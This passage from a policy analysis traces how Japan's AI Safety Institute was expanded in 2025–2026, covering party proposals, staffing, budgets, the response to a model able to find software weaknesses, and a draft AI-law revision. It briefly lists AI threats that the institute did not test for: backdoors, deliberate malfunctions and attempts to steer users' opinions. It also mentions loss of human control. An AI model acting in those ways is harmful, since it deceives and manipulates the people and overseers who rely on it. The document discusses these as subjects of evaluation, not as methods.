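- enlarge J-AISI from 30 staff to 60 as a first step, with the British institute as the benchmark for both numbers and quality;
- have every ministry lend staff to J-AISI, and those most involved in digital policy lend several;
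- let J-AISI hire experts from Japan and abroad on its own authority, with higher and more flexible pay than civil servants receive;
- make the Cabinet Office jointly responsible for J-AISI's work, with stable operating grants from both the Cabinet Office and METI;
- consider holding an international AI summit in Japan at an early date.

The proposal does not name Taira, although it is on his website. By late April 2026 he chaired the subcommittee and was acting head of the headquarters above it, according to PR Times' *Former Digital Minister Masaaki Taira* (2026), a press release about one of his talks. It is not clear when he took up these posts, but if he already held them in December, he was as responsible for the proposal as he had been for the project team's white papers.

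On 12 December, a week before the proposal, Asia News Network reported in *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025) that the government's draft AI plan already called for doubling the staff "immediately". Officials had shown the draft to the LDP's digital headquarters on 10 December, though party members could have pressed for the increase before then, perhaps after hearing from Murakami. The proposal went further than the reported plan on secondments, pay and control of the institute, which would determine whether J-AISI could find and keep another 30 people.

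On 19 December, the date of the proposal, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told the government's AI Strategy Headquarters, a body of cabinet ministers, to aim for a much larger number, 200 staff, "on a par with Britain". She also wanted staff from every ministry and an early AI summit in Japan. The Cabinet Office set her instruction beside the party's requests in slides from early 2026, *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応（AISIの機能強化、AIサミットについて）*. Her instruction and the proposal had so much in common on the same day that the party and the government had probably coordinated, or the same officials had advised both. Neither text shows where the shared ideas began. Takaichi knew the institute well, having been science minister when it opened.

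### What the government adopted

The Cabinet Office agreed with the party that J-AISI was too weak. In its early 2026 slides, the Cabinet Office wrote that J-AISI lacked the staff and money to build evaluation tools or evaluate models itself, and so had only produced guides for companies. J-AISI had hired NEC and other companies to build the tool it released under its own name. It used the work of the national research institutes but did not direct them. It also did not check models for backdoors (hidden ways to control a system), deliberate malfunctions or attempts to steer users' opinions.

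The supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 provided 8.8 billion yen to strengthen J-AISI, about 23 times what the institute received in the previous year's supplementary budget. The party's proposal asked the government to spend this money well, so it was not the source of the budget. The Cabinet Office planned to spend the money on computing capacity, methods of checking AI output in Japanese, tests for AI agents, and research on the safety of robots that work with people. It also set aside money to study how to evaluate advanced models before release, in preparation for a dedicated testing facility.

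Staffing grew more slowly. A Cabinet Office plan of 7 April 2026 still put J-AISI at 31 people, including some who also worked at IPA or the research institute RIKEN. The plan was to reach 60 during fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028, which was half of Takaichi's target, and it set no goal beyond that. Britain's institute had about 200 staff in September 2025, including 90 specialists, and was aiming for 300.

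From mid-February officials asked ministries to lend J-AISI staff for one or two years. They were looking for 13 people, to arrive between April and July:

| Work | People sought |
|---|---|
| Safety guidelines for fields such as healthcare, robotics, finance and education, with data quality and certification | 5 |
| Running the institute | 3 |
| AI security and national security | 3 |
| Cooperation with foreign institutes | 1 |
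| Surveys of how people use AI, including misuse | 1 |

Even with all 13, J-AISI would have needed about 16 more people to reach 60. The government was instead looking to researchers and engineers for most of its new technical staff, so the party's request about pay was important. In early 2026 METI and IPA were revising their rules so that J-AISI could offer high and flexible salaries.

The change of control was harder, because the Cabinet Office could become jointly responsible for J-AISI only if parliament amended the law. In April officials still had to study this and stable funding, which they aimed to do by the end of spring. Switzerland had already announced that it would host the 2027 summit, so Japan began working towards hosting one in 2028 or later.

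The April plan contains some direct evidence of the party's influence. Officials attributed the recruitment to both Takaichi's instruction and the party's proposal, but cited only the proposal as the reason for studying joint control and stable funding. They also said some ministries had approached them about secondments because of the party's proposal and other requests. No comparable evidence is known for the 2023 proposal. The party seems to have had most effect on how J-AISI would be run, while Takaichi set the more ambitious target for its size.

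The Cabinet Office proposed a "Japanese model" instead of simply copying Britain. Companies, researchers and public bodies would build shared benchmarks, which the government could use for its own evaluations. J-AISI would also give technical help to officials writing guidelines or laws. This approach could make better use of a small staff, but it gave J-AISI a long list of work, from school and hospital guidelines to tests of whether AI gives help with chemical and biological weapons. During the consultations someone advised the Cabinet Office to set priorities according to J-AISI's resources and timetable. The Cabinet Office made enlarging J-AISI one of six themes for revising the national AI plan, according to its *人工知能基本計画の改定に向けて* (2026).

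### Taira on the institute in 2026

Taira spoke about J-AISI's origins at a business summit in Tokyo on 26 April 2026, in the same talk in which he said that his project teams' work almost becomes national policy. According to the organiser's summary, which PR Times carried on 14 May, he described J-AISI as the first such institute in Asia, founded under Takaichi and originating in a proposal by an LDP project team. The evidence from 2023 does not support so simple an origin. The subcommittee claimed less in its AI white paper of May 2026. Its list of policies that had followed from three earlier white papers included the AI Strategy Council, the business guidelines and the AI law, but not J-AISI.

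In the same talk Taira explained how a party idea reaches the government. Legislators "plant" ideas in February and March and finish their proposals by late April. The LDP adds them to its growth strategy at the end of May, and the government publishes its own strategy two or three weeks later. The new white paper followed this calendar. The subcommittee settled its contents on 23 April, an English overview, *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026), is dated the same month, and the full Japanese text came out on 19 May. The emergency proposals of December 2023 and December 2025 fell outside the calendar, which suggests that the party did not want to leave J-AISI until the next round.

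In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its Claude Mythos model to the public, because the model could find large numbers of unknown weaknesses in major software by itself. The company gave access only to a limited group of organisations. The LDP's cybersecurity headquarters, which Taira now also led, sent the government an emergency proposal. He told Jiji Press that news of talks between the American government, Anthropic and financial institutions had prompted the proposal.

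Japan began with banks, which Taira considered especially likely targets. On 24 April the Financial Services Agency started a project with the Bank of Japan, the Tokyo Stock Exchange and the country's three largest banks. In the interview, Taira said that J-AISI and the National Cybersecurity Office would "thoroughly support" the agency. He also wanted to protect other essential services, and at the April summit he had mentioned electricity, gas, communications and transport. He planned to do this through a public-private council that the cybersecurity office would lead and J-AISI would join.

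Taira gave J-AISI a supporting role here and did not explain what its staff would do for the banks. The institute could tell the regulator how capable different models were, and by October it had tested several for their ability to develop attack code. It was less suited to protecting the banks' systems. Taira also argued that Japan could start without Mythos, since some earlier models had similar abilities to find weaknesses. That makes sense for defence, because a bank can repair a weakness whichever model finds it. But tests of an older model would not show how much more an attacker could do with Mythos.

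Taira was still concerned about Japan's access to AI models. He expected developers to offer their most powerful models only to trusted partners, and said Japan must not be "left out". A senior Anthropic official had promised him the company's cooperation, and he thought the LDP had built trust with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google since 2023. But he said the risks now involved diplomacy and security, which companies could not judge alone, so the prime minister's office had to work with the White House.

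In the full white paper, the subcommittee called J-AISI the technical core of AI policy and repeated its requests for staff, secondments, pay and funding. The LDP also asked the cybersecurity office to use J-AISI's knowledge and contacts when responding to Mythos. Under Article 16 of the AI law, the government can investigate cases of harm and ask companies for information but cannot punish a refusal. The party's most important new proposal was that the government consider penalties for companies that ignored such requests in bad faith. It warned that Japan might otherwise know less in an emergency than governments with stronger powers.

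In a keynote on 12 June, Taira named four risks that no country could manage alone: cyberattacks, biological weapons, AI systems that develop autonomously, and loss of human control. According to the organiser's summary, Boston Global Forum's *From Hiroshima to the AI Age* (2026), he called for international rules modelled on the control of nuclear weapons. He insisted that China take part because, he argued, rules that bound only Western countries would leave others free to advance without limits. J-AISI does not appear in the summary, though two of the four risks, cyberattacks and biological weapons, are also on the institute's evaluation list.

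### Could J-AISI test models before release?

The party wanted developers to commission evaluations from J-AISI, so this aim depends on the developers' consent. J-AISI's memorandums with Anthropic and OpenAI may not be enough. The Cabinet Office's summary of the Anthropic agreement covers sharing information about evaluation, developing tools and benchmarks, and discussing the direction of the technology, but does not mention access to unreleased models. American officials, by contrast, had agreements with both companies to test models before release.

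Even the British institute has no legal right to see a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that its pre-release evaluations have found dozens of vulnerabilities but depend on developers' goodwill. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Britain got its access back after 17 days. The episode supports Taira's point in May that Japan would have to deal with the White House as well as the companies. J-AISI had far fewer staff and much less testing experience than the British institute, so it would probably have less to bargain with.

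J-AISI could still offer developers tests in Japanese, which a company may value if it wants to sell its model in Japan. The institute has helped to lead international work on testing in different languages. Under the April plan, it would build a testing environment and then evaluate new products from companies that had signed memorandums, starting with language models and moving on to agents and robots. This seems a realistic way to do some pre-release work, but developers could still decide which models to share and when.

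On 11 November 2026, officials presented a Cabinet Office working group with a draft outline for revising the AI law, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). Under the draft, companies that provide AI above a certain level of ability would have to take safety measures against specified risks and report to the government. The government could recommend further measures and, if necessary, order them, with penalties for companies that disobeyed. Less capable systems and other risks would be left to existing laws and guidelines.

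The outline is close to what the LDP had wanted. In May the party had asked for penalties and for continued study of safety reports from companies whose AI is important to society. Three of the working group's seven members, the lawyers Jun Okada and Keiji Tonomura and the law professor Naoto Ikegai, had also been in the group that worked on the party's white paper. Okada had helped with the first white paper in 2023 as well. But officials had their own reason for the review, a growing concern that misuse or unexpected behaviour of powerful AI could endanger lives.

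The outline would not by itself give J-AISI access to unreleased models. A company can report on its safety measures without handing over the model, and the working group had not yet decided what J-AISI's role should be or which stages of research, development and release the law should cover. If the duties began only when a company offered a service to the public, they would come too late for pre-release evaluation. Members had also raised the problem of enforcement abroad at the group's first meeting in October. If Japan could not make foreign developers comply, the burden would fall mainly on Japanese companies, and J-AISI would still need permission to test most of the world's leading models.
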